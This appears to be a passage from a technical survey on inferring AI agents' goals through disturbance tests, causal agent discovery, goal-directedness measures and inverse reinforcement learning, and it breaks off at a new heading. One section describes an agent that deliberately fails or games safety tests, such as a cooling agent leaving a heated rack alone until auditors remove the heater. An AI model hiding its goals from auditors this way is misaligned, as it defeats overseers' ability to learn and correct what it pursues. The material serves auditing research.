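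The heater also cannot show whether the agent cares about a rack's temperature or about the sensor reading. Powers argues that a control system can only control what it senses. A pilot who keeps the artificial horizon centred on the instrument panel also keeps the aircraft level, but if the instrument were faulty, the horizon could be centred while the aircraft tilted. If the auditor made rack 2's sensor read h too high, an agent with no other source of information would respond exactly as if the rack were h hotter. The two goals would lead to different actions only if the agent could check the sensor against something else.

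### People guessing a known intention

People infer each other's goals all the time. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) tested how well they do it, using a task with a known answer. Two people each put a pen through one end of a knotted rubber band and moved it over a whiteboard. One was told to keep the knot over a dot. The other moved freely, so the first person had to make opposite movements to keep the knot in place. Viewers watched a 32-second video and guessed the first person's instructions.

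| Study | Viewers | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at university open days | 102 | 0 |
| 2, online, viewers new to the task | 203 | 26 (13 per cent) |
| 3, told to watch the knot | 40 | 5 (13 per cent) |
| 3, told to watch the pen | 39 | 4 (10 per cent) |

The paper also gives the number of viewers in the first study as 104, but whichever number is correct, no viewer identified the task. Many thought the person had to draw something, such as two boxing kangaroos or a map of Crete. Others thought the task was to copy the second person or do the opposite. After hearing the true answer and watching again, most viewers in the first two studies rated that answer as likely to be correct.

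The low scores in the third study are the most useful result for an auditor. Viewers told to watch the knot reported looking at it more but did not score significantly better. The video also contained plenty of disturbances, since the second person kept pulling at the knot. Most viewers didn't propose the right variable, even though the video showed the evidence for it.

These studies show that what a person first thinks an agent is drawing, building or copying can be a side effect of its actual goal. They don't show how well people would do with the full test, because the results come from one short video of an unusual task and viewers could not interfere with the knot themselves.

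Willett and colleagues also built a computer model whose only goal was to keep the knot in place. Its pen movements had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. The model fitted best when it held the knot slightly away from the dot. The researchers attribute this offset to the person's viewing angle, from which the knot looked centred. An auditor who measures a target from outside could similarly find a small, steady error that the agent cannot see.

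The good fit doesn't prove that the person was controlling the knot, because somebody told to mirror the other pen would have moved in almost the same way. The researchers know the goal because they gave the instructions. An auditor who doesn't know it could tie a third band to the knot and pull on it. The person would compensate for the pull if they were controlling the knot, but not if they were mirroring the other pen.

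### Learning what an agent can do

Some experiments on black-box agents recover a causal model without testing for a goal. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that queries an agent through a simulator. Each query gives a starting situation and a list of actions. The agent carries out as many actions as it can, and the program records how far the agent got and the resulting situation.

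For example, the program might instruct a delivery agent to load the same package into a truck twice. The agent stops after the first step, with the package in the truck. This shows that loading moves the package, and suggests that the package has to be outside the truck before the agent can load it.

In *Learning Causally Accurate Models for Autonomous Assessment of Deterministic Black-Box Agents* (2024), Verma and Srivastava calculate that even an agent with only two actions and five yes/no facts has about 280 million possible models. Their program avoids checking these one at a time. It takes one fact and one action and considers three possibilities: the fact must be true before the action, must be false, or doesn't matter. It treats the action's effects the same way. It then looks for a query whose answer would differ between two of the possibilities, and discards any possibility that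 the agent's answer contradicts. This also eliminates every more detailed model built on the discarded possibility.

In tests on ten standard planning problems, the program needed between 17 and 535 queries. The smallest problem had three actions, and the card game that took the most queries had ten. Verma and Srivastava prove that the resulting model is correct if the agent's world is deterministic and fully visible and the user supplies a suitable vocabulary. The program also needs a list of the agent's actions and a compatible simulator.

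Choosing the agent's starting situation prevents some of the errors that come from learning from recordings. If a delivery agent has only handled blue crates, a program that learns from its log might infer that a crate has to be blue. Verma and Srivastava's program can test this by starting the agent with a crate of another colour.

However, the program chooses the actions, so the agent's answers contain no information about which actions it would choose. Two agents could have the same abilities, but one might deliver crates to customers while the other uses them to block a corridor. An auditor can use the model to learn what an agent's actions affect, but not what its goal is. The model would still be useful preparation for the test for the controlled variable, which requires predicting what would happen if the agent didn't resist.

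### Variables that nobody tests, and targets that vary together

Both the maze experiments and the test for the controlled variable depend on the auditor's list of candidates. *Looking At Behavior through Control Theory Glasses* notes that the test can rule out a particular purpose but can never prove that an agent has none, because the agent may be controlling something else. *Ensoul* (2023), a paper on self-organising machines, adds that finding the variable a system controls during one task doesn't reveal which others it could control, or what would make it switch between them. For example, a coding agent that protects the test results while it edits files might protect something different once it has access to email.

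Candidate targets that vary together are a particular problem. In the video game with the coin, moving the coin separated two possible targets, the coin and the end of the level, and the agent ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated this experiment with the same result, then varied the training. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was placed. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a result for one agent holds for another that does the same job, because their training may have separated different features.

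Agents trained in the same environment can learn different targets. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents trained to reach a yellow line. These agents could learn to look for either the colour or the shape. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training, could switch an agent's preference. The researchers traced this to which of the image's three colour channels (red, green or blue) the agent used to detect the object.

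This explanation also shows how an auditor could misidentify an agent's target if it is a feature the auditor has no name for. Suppose an agent chooses a yellow gem over a red line, and the auditor concludes that it seeks yellow things. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that seeks whatever is bright in the green channel would make the same choice. It would also go to a green object, which the auditor would not expect.

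### Disturbances that are too weak or too strong

A weak disturbance may not show which variable the agent is controlling. Marken describes a person who keeps the size of a rectangle constant by adjusting its height while a computer changes its width. The person could be controlling the area or the perimeter. Suppose the rectangle starts as a square with sides of 10. If the width changes to 11, a person controlling the area sets the height to 9.09, and one controlling the perimeter sets it to 9. These heights are hard to tell apart. If the width changes to 16, the heights are 6.25 and 4.

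Random variation makes weak disturbances even harder to interpret. In the cooling room, the auditor has to tell whether the average temperature on rack 1 is 0 or −h/2, while the temperature varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the auditor needs about 31/h² readings. That is nearly 800 readings for a heater with h = 0.2 and eight for one with h = 2.

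A disturbance can be too strong for the agent to correct fully. Suppose the cooling agent holds the average of the racks, and the auditor sets h to 10. The agent should add 5 units, but the cooler has only 3 units of spare capacity, so the racks settle at −3 and 7. The formula for the weights would then give rack 1 a weight of 0.7, although the true weight is 0.5.

Trained agents can get gradually worse before they fail completely, so the auditor may not notice when a disturbance becomes too strong. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) tested four agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. The performance of all four fell roughly linearly as random noise in the cart's motion increased. An agent that resists half of a strong disturbance might therefore be trying to resist all of it.

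Applying a disturbance at several strengths helps the auditor detect when the agent has reached its limits. If the agent's correction doubles when the disturbance doubles, the auditor can be more confident that the agent is still within them. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) used graded disturbances on 21 simulated agents in 168 trials, with pushes of 5 and 10 newtons, gravity increased to 110 per cent, and different amounts of noise added to observations and actions. The paper still describes the space of possible disturbances as "effectively unbounded".

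A disturbance also has to last long enough for the agent's resistance to show. When a constant disturbance of size h begins, Kennaway's controller leaves an error of h e^(−kt) after time t. With k = 100, 37 per cent of the error remains after 0.01 seconds, but less than 1 per cent after 0.05 seconds. An auditor who measured only the first few milliseconds would conclude that nothing was resisting the disturbance.

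### Failure to respond and reactions to the test

An agent may have a goal and still fail a test for it because it lacks an ability the test requires. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to reach a reward on the side of a maze indicated by a cue at the start. Both succeeded in at least 97 per cent of ordinary runs. One had an internal memory, while the other apparently kept track of the cue by walking along the wall on the correct side.

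The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without one, the probability fell to 0.107 or 0.004, depending on the cue. The push had erased this agent's only record of where the reward was, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that it was not pursuing the reward.

The way an agent fails can help show whether it has a different goal or lacks the ability to reach the intended one. In the coin experiments, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separated runs in which the agent died or got stuck from runs in which it missed the coin and still reached the end. Only the second kind suggests a different goal, because the agent was able to complete the level.

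The evidence is less clear for agents built on language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This suggests that the agent was not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

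The researchers then added a useless key to the grid. The agent picked it up in 17 of 100 runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. The agent might treat keys as valuable, or it might expect to need one because keys usually open doors. Stating in the prompt that the grid has no doors would help to separate these explanations, provided the agent understands and believes the statement.

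Arghal and colleagues also warn that an agent with a misaligned goal could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves its goal. Similarly, an agent that recognises the disturbance in the test for the controlled variable as a test can choose not to resist it. If the cooling agent protects rack 1 and has learned that auditors remove their heaters after ten minutes, it could leave the heated rack alone until then and appear to have no interest in it. An agent with no plan to deceive might also leave the rack alone if it inferred from the heater that the engineers wanted the rack warmer.

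An auditor could wait for ordinary disturbances, such as a fan failing on rack 2, instead of causing unusual ones. The agent would have less reason to suspect a test, but the auditor would lose control over the timing. Fans may fail more often under heavy loads, so the load could again be a confounder. A better approach is to imitate an ordinary failure at random times, which keeps the experiment's main advantage as long as the agent cannot tell the imitation from a real failure.

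## Finding goals by changing how actions lead to outcomes

An auditor can also change how an agent's actions lead to outcomes, then check whether the agent adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this idea. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would behave differently once its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit qualifies, because it would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

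The definition comes with an experimental procedure that is meant to identify which variable a system adapts its behavior to influence. An ordinary causal graph does not identify that variable.

### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

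pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. The ordinary causal graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The graph would be the same for a mouse that always goes right out of habit.

A mechanised causal graph adds a second node for each variable to represent the rule that sets its value. The rule for the choice is the mouse's policy. The rule for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, p, and the rule for getting the cheese depends on q. Arrows can also run from one rule to another.

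Suppose q falls to 0.1 and the mouse knows about the change. Going left now gives it a better chance of getting the cheese, so it changes its policy, and the graph has an arrow from the cheese rule to the policy. If p falls to 0.25 instead, the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose, so it should also switch to going left. The graph therefore also has an arrow from the slip rule to the policy. If the mouse went right only out of habit, the graph would have neither arrow.

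The mouse can learn about a change by playing many rounds. To change a rule, the experimenter applies the change in every round and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. To change only a variable, the experimenter intervenes in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse cannot adapt its policy.

### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph from experiments. For every pair of nodes W and V, the experimenter fixes all the other nodes, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does, the algorithm adds an arrow from W to V.

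The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To separate goals from means, the algorithm looks for "terminal" arrows. An arrow from the rule for W to the rule for V is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. The rule for V still responds to the rule for W after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
2. The rule for V stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

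The arrow from the slip rule to the policy fails the first test, because the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from the cheese rule passes the first test automatically, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph. It also passes the second test, because the mouse has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is if its choice no longer affects its position.

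Algorithm 2 then labels the ordinary variables. For each terminal arrow from the rule for W to the rule for V, it labels V a decision and W a utility. Here the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither. The algorithm assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

### The five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together return the correct graph under five assumptions.

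1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent. If an agent can raise its utility only by influencing another agent's policy, the algorithm labels its decision and its utility as ordinary variables.
2. Every agent chooses the best policy after every change to a rule. If an agent doesn't notice a change or cannot adapt to it, the arrows into its policy may be missing, and the algorithm may not find the agent at all.
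3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. Otherwise it might switch policies for no reason during an experiment, and the algorithm could draw an arrow from a rule that doesn't matter to the agent.
4. Only decisions have rules with terminal arrows pointing to them. Otherwise the algorithm would label a variable as a decision whenever its rule adapted in the same way.
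5. The experimenter can give each variable any deterministic rule. If the experimenter could only move q between 0.6 and 0.9, no change in q would alter the mouse's best choice, and the algorithm would miss the mouse's goal.

Under weaker conditions, the algorithm can still find real decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions. Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. The second is probably the bigger problem for an auditor, because many trained agents cannot adapt in the way it requires.

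### Changing the cooling on one rack

The procedure can add to what disturbance tests reveal about the cooling agent. Tests with a heater could not distinguish an agent that holds the average of the two racks' temperatures steady from one that minimises the sum of their squares. Suppose the auditor instead makes cooling half as effective on one rack and gives the agent time to adapt fully. The table lists the commands that different agents would send for a heat load of D.

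| Agent | Half as effective on rack 2 | Half as effective on rack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds rack 1 | 0.9 D | 1.8 D |
| Holds rack 2 | 1.8 D | 0.9 D |
| Holds the average | 1.2 D | 1.2 D |
| Minimises T1² + T2² | 1.08 D | 1.08 D |
| Cannot adapt | 0.9 D | 0.9 D |

Each of the five agents would send a different combination of commands. Algorithm 2 would label only rack 1's temperature as a utility for the first agent, and both temperatures for the third and fourth. The third and fourth agents would therefore get the same labels, but the sizes of their commands would distinguish them.

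The last row shows the main difficulty for an audit. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a policy produced by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent under their definition, because it no longer changes after training. They treat the training process as the agent instead. Similarly, a thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired its heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

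An auditor with access to the training process could retrain the agent in each changed environment. But this would show what the training process adapts to, which may differ from what the finished agent pursues. The video-game agent described earlier ran past the coin when researchers moved it, while agents trained with the coin in varied positions learned to collect it. An auditor who retrained the first agent with the coin in different places could wrongly conclude that its goal was the coin.

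Agents built on language models may be easier to test because they can adapt without retraining. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter imagined lowering gravity in a simulation containing such an agent. The agent notices the change, reasons about it and moves differently, although its weights stay the same. Its policy hasn't changed if "policy" means the function from everything in its context to its next action, but it has if "policy" means how the agent acts within the episode. An auditor could use the second meaning and give the agent enough practice rounds in one context to learn the new rule. If the agent still didn't adapt, the auditor could not tell whether it was indifferent to the outcome or had failed to understand the change.

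### Choosing the variables and paying for the experiments

The auditor must choose the variables in advance, and this choice affects which ones are labelled decisions or utilities. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. If the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph omits only the blueprint, or the utility if it omits only the correctness of the readings.

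In general, if a graph leaves out an agent's real utility, the algorithm labels the variables that directly affect that utility as utilities. If the cooling agent cared only about preventing hardware failures, and the auditor left hardware failures off the list of variables, the algorithm would report temperature as the agent's goal.

The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of nodes. Even if every node had only two settings, Algorithm 1 could need 192 experiments for the mouse's six nodes and about 10 million for ten variables and their ten rules. After many of the changes, the auditor would also have to wait for the agent to adapt. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods of causal discovery exist but usually need more assumptions.

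In the online discussion, Kenton suggested combining variables to reduce the work required. Kenton expected this would still show whether an agent was present, but not necessarily how many agents there were or which variables were their decisions and utilities. In the paper's reinforcement learning example, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents with different utilities, while a coarser graph contains only one agent. This limitation is serious for an auditor, who needs to identify an agent's utility as well as detect the agent.

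### Is there a real line between variables and rules?

Roman Leventov made a more basic objection in a comment on the forum post that announced *Discovering Agents*. Leventov argued that the formalism gives no way to tell which nodes are ordinary variables and which are rules. Leventov also thought it dangerous to assume that a policy stays fixed within a round, because agents that can reflect may change their policy after a single event. Leventov concluded that the paper does not provide a valid method for discovering agents from real data.

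Another commenter asked where the division comes from. One of the paper's authors agreed that the method relies on it, but pointed to an appendix that derives it from repeated play. In the appendix's example, a program repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what it picked and received in the first. Leaving the first round's variables out of the graph turns this dependence into a direct arrow from the reward rule to the policy.

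This works well when a task has clear rounds and the agent learns between them. It is less helpful for an agent that works on one long task and revises its plans along the way, as many software agents do.

The same commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so the reflex reflects a decision by evolution. Like retraining an AI agent, this explains how the behaviour arose but doesn't show that the finished system can adapt to bring about an outcome.

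The author said that the procedure was mainly meant to clarify concepts. An experiment that somebody could run in principle can help researchers reason about incentives, even if nobody runs it.

The paper's example of a recommendation system supports this defence. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Their graph suggested that the system would then have no incentive to influence those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past users' behaviour. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. The mechanised graph shows this dependence, which the original graph omits. An auditor could use the same reasoning to decide which rule to change, without running the full procedure.

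### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Algorithm 2 only labels a variable as a utility or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a continuous measure that does not need separate nodes for rules. The paper criticises the earlier method from *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott also co-wrote, for giving different results for essentially the same mouse, depending on whether the graph includes rule nodes.

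The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, asks how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility. An agent can pursue a utility with more or less skill, so the method builds a range of predicted policies. For each level of expected utility, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. In standard decision processes, these policies have the same form as the randomising agents in inverse reinforcement learning, with a number β that sets how closely they follow the utility. For a single decision with k possible actions,

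MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k) ]

Here π_β(a|s) is the predicted probability of the action the agent took, and the second term is the score of a random guess. For a series of decisions, the method adds up the differences.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8 and has an average log score of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After ten choices by the first mouse, the evidence would typically favour the cheese-seeking policy by about seven to one.

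MEG is zero for any utility the agent cannot affect, and rescaling a utility does not change its MEG. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. An auditor would therefore need to check separately whether the agent raises or lowers the utility.

If the auditor has no candidate utility, a program can search a class of utilities for the one that best predicts the agent's actions. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a grid of 40 squares, using a small neural network to represent candidate utilities in the search. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it off course. In the first experiment, they replaced a growing share of the moves of the best policy for the true reward with random ones.

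| Share of random moves | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30 per cent | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50 per cent | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90 per cent | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fell towards zero as behaviour became more random, as a measure of goal-directedness should. But when 10 per cent of moves were random, the search found a utility that scored more than ten times as high as the true reward, so the highest-scoring utility is not necessarily the one that shaped the agent.

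The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal larger, so that it was easier to reach.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward was much lower with larger goals, although it rose slightly from three squares to four. Larger goals make the task easier, so many policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The score from the search over utilities stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better. An auditor who chose the best-scoring utility would attribute to the agent a narrower goal than the one it was optimised for. With one goal square, the search's score was lower than the true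 reward's, probably because the search got stuck before finding the best utility. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search gives only a lower bound on the best possible score.

They also prove that if an agent affects a distant outcome only through certain earlier variables, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. Suppose an agent's weekly reports can win a contract renewal only by improving the client's opinion of the firm. An auditor could then find evidence of goal-directedness from the client's opinion, without waiting for the renewal. But the measure of goal-directedness could not show that the good opinion was only a means to the renewal.

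An action log can supply the agent's behaviour, but the method also needs a way to run other policies in the environment, such as a simulator. The score again depends on which variables the auditor chooses. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the auditor leaves out the variable the agent's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low.

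MEG also describes behaviour only in the conditions where the auditor measures it. Rack 1's temperature and the average temperature of both racks would get the same score from the original cooling log. If the auditor changed the cooling on one rack and the agent adapted, the two scores could differ. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying MEG to behaviour under interventions but leave this for future work. Doing so would bring it closer to Kenton and colleagues' method.

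### Starting from the goal and recovering beliefs

How an agent adapts also depends on what it knows about its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment to adapt well to a wide range of changes. This result covers tasks in which the agent's actions affect its utility directly, without first changing the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the conclusion also holds when actions change the environment.

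An observer can use this to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* gives an algorithm and a small example. In the example, an agent guesses whether a variable A is 0 or 1, and its utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Another variable, B, may affect A. The observer does not know that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0.

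The observer asks which guess is best under a mixture of two interventions. With probability q, B is set to 0 and A follows its usual rule. Otherwise, A is set to 1. A guess of 0 is then correct with probability 0.7q, and a guess of 1 with probability 1 − 0.7q. The best guess changes at q = 5/7, and from this point the observer can work out the unknown probability:

P(A = 0 | B = 0) = 1 / (2 × 5/7) = 0.7

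Repeating the procedure with B set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so B affects A.

The algorithm can also recover arrows within and between time steps if the environment's rules stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm where irrigation raises soil moisture in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season. An observer who applied the algorithm to two rainy days would conclude that irrigation does not affect moisture.

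The observer must know the complete utility function, every variable, and whether each variable is a decision, a utility or neither. The observer must also be able to determine the optimal policy under every mixture of interventions on individual variables. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

This is the reverse of a goal audit, because the observer supplies the goal and recovers the agent's model of the world. If the observer supplied the wrong goal, they would recover the wrong model. If a correct guess of 0 were worth twice as much to the agent as a correct guess of 1, the same switch at q = 5/7 would mean the agent believed the probability was 0.47, not 0.7.

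In this small example, the observer could also use the method to learn about the goal. If the observer set A directly and told the agent the odds, the agent would not need to know how B affects A. It would switch its guess to 0 when the probability that A is 0 reached one half if both correct guesses were worth the same, or one third if a correct guess of 0 were worth twice as much. Amin and Singh used similar gambles to measure rewards. Learning about the goal this way requires knowing that the agent's utility depends on A, which an auditor searching for a goal may not know.

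The method could be more useful to an auditor who already has good evidence about the goal. In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, the observer knew the AI's utility but could not predict its behavior without knowing how the AI expected blood pressure to affect recovery. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) proposes studying the causal beliefs of agents that do not act optimally, including which parts of their environment they consider safe to manipulate. Knowing these beliefs could help an auditor predict how an agent would pursue a known goal.

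## Inverse reinforcement learning and goal inference in practice

Finding an agent's goal is much easier when the observer already has a list of possible goals and only has to work out which one best explains the agent's actions. Researchers call this goal recognition, and it has produced some of the most accurate results. Recovering a reward function without a list is harder, and most attempts to do it for language models study single responses instead of action logs.

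### Choosing from a list of goals

Bayesian goal inference starts with a probability for each goal, called the prior. After each action, the observer multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that an agent with that goal would act this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

Suppose an agent in a maze is equally likely to want a red, yellow or blue gem. It picks up a key, which it would do with probability 0.8 if it wanted the yellow or blue gem and 0.1 if it wanted the red one. The probability of red falls to 0.06, and yellow and blue rise to 0.47 each. The agent then turns back for a second key, which it would do with probability 0.6 if it wanted blue and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of blue rises to 0.84.

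The difficult part is estimating how likely each action is under each goal, especially if the agent makes mistakes. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that an agent plans a few steps ahead, searching a random amount each time, then carries out that partial plan and plans again. Their program keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match the agent's movements. In one maze, an agent wastes its only key and can no longer reach the blue gem, but the program still infers that the gem was its goal.

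Tan and colleagues compared this program with a Bayesian form of IRL. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a recording.

| Task | Goals on the list | Planning model | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, given the recordings in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
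| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing on two of the four tasks. It has to work out good actions for every goal in every possible state, and the server task has about 10^30 states. A version focused on the states that occur in the recordings beat the planning model on all four tasks. The recordings therefore contained enough information to distinguish the goals, and the ordinary version failed for lack of computation.

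Most of the simulated agents in this test planned the way the program assumed. On recordings of five people, the program was right 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks, so it can tolerate some error in its model of planning.

The method needs a complete list of goals and a model of the environment. If an attacker had a goal that was not among the 20, the program would still divide all the probability among those 20 and could assign a high probability to a wrong one. If two goals on the list predict the same actions, as the cooling agent's two possible goals do, the log cannot change their relative probability.

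### Goal recognition without a hand-written model

Writing a model of the environment by hand takes expert knowledge. *Goal Recognition via Variational Causality* (Wen and Amado, 2025) uses practice runs instead. For each candidate goal, a program learns by trial and error to reach that goal. It then measures how quickly and consistently each state follows each action in those runs, and condenses the results into a table that links actions to goals. To recognise another agent's goal, it combines this table with the value it learned for each action.

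The tests covered 210 problems, each with four possible goals. On recordings without added noise, the method averaged 91 per cent accuracy for stacking blocks, 96 per cent for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and 94 per cent for moving around a grid. The better of two earlier learning-based methods scored 84, 97 and 89 per cent respectively. With only a tenth of the agent's steps visible, the new method scored between 85 and 97 per cent.

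These accuracies need some care because they do not all fit the same way of scoring. The earlier methods' scores match one that treats each of the four goals as a separate yes-or-no question, so a method that rejected every goal would score 75 per cent. The new method's scores do not. For blocks with 30 per cent of steps visible, Wen and Amado report that it found every true goal and named no false ones, which would score 100 per cent, yet they give its accuracy as 90 per cent.

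The table that Wen and Amado call a causal graph differs from the graphs an auditor would get from a log. Its data come from the program's own practice runs towards known goals. The "interventions" raise numbers in the table for actions the program has observed and do not change the agent's surroundings. The results show that practice can replace a hand-written model when the goals are known, but they are not evidence that causal discovery can find an unknown goal.

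### Rewards as readable code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions as short Python programs. An auditor can read these programs, unlike the neural networks that many IRL methods produce. The method works on recordings with many steps, and the researchers gave the language model no description of the task.

The language model receives recordings of a skilled agent and writes several candidate programs. Each program takes a state of the world and returns a score, which should be high for states from the skilled agent's recordings and low for states from other recordings, such as those of an agent acting at random. The language model then receives the states that a candidate scored incorrectly and rewrites the code. The best programs go on to the next round. If necessary, the researchers train a new agent on the best program and add its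 behaviour to the negative examples.

In BabyAI, a set of simulated mazes with instructions such as "go to the red ball", eight recordings of skilled behaviour per task were enough to separate the two kinds of state perfectly. To check whether the programs also worked as rewards, Sapora and colleagues trained new agents on them. An agent trained on several tasks at once succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one trained on the true reward. An older IRL method, GAIL, reached 31 per cent with 2,000 recordings per task.

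Perfect separation did not always produce a good reward. On a task that involved opening a matching door, agents trained on the recovered program succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. The method also did less well at controlling a simulated human body. The researchers suspect that the language model could not interpret the long lists of numbers describing each state.

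The choice of examples also gave the method help that an auditor might not have. Each BabyAI task ends when the agent succeeds, so the researchers used only the last state of each skilled recording as a positive example. An agent that keeps a room cool has no such final state. In a test on Android phones, the skilled recordings came from the Clock app and the negative ones from other apps, so a program could tell many of them apart just by recognising the Clock app.

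A readable reward can still mislead. When an agent got stuck on a long task, the researchers asked the language model to add terms that reward progress along the way. Such terms can speed up learning without being part of the goal. An auditor who read "one point for approaching the key" could not tell from the code whether the original agent valued keys or only needed one to open a door.

### What a language model's responses can show about its training

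A language model's training often includes a stage in which a reward model, a program that imitates human judgements, scores its responses. Several groups have tried to recover this reward by comparing the model's responses before and after that stage. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the usual training objective, which raises the reward but penalises changes from the original model. If training finds the best balance, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

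R(x,y) = β log( P_after(y|x) / P_before(y|x) ) + c(x)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and c(x) is an unknown number for each prompt. If training doubled the probability of a polite reply and halved that of a rude one, the polite reply's reward would be higher than the rude one's by β log 4, or about 1.39β.

IRL is much less ambiguous for single responses, because there are no future states with unknown values. The unknown c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which is better.

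The formula also implies that the methods below describe only what one stage of training encouraged, not everything the finished model pursues. If the model already flattered users before that stage and training did not change how often it did so, flattery would not appear in the recovered reward. The methods also need the model from before that stage, which the auditor of a commercial product may not have. Each takes a prompt and one response, so none can process an agent's action log without changes.

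### The Alignment Auditor

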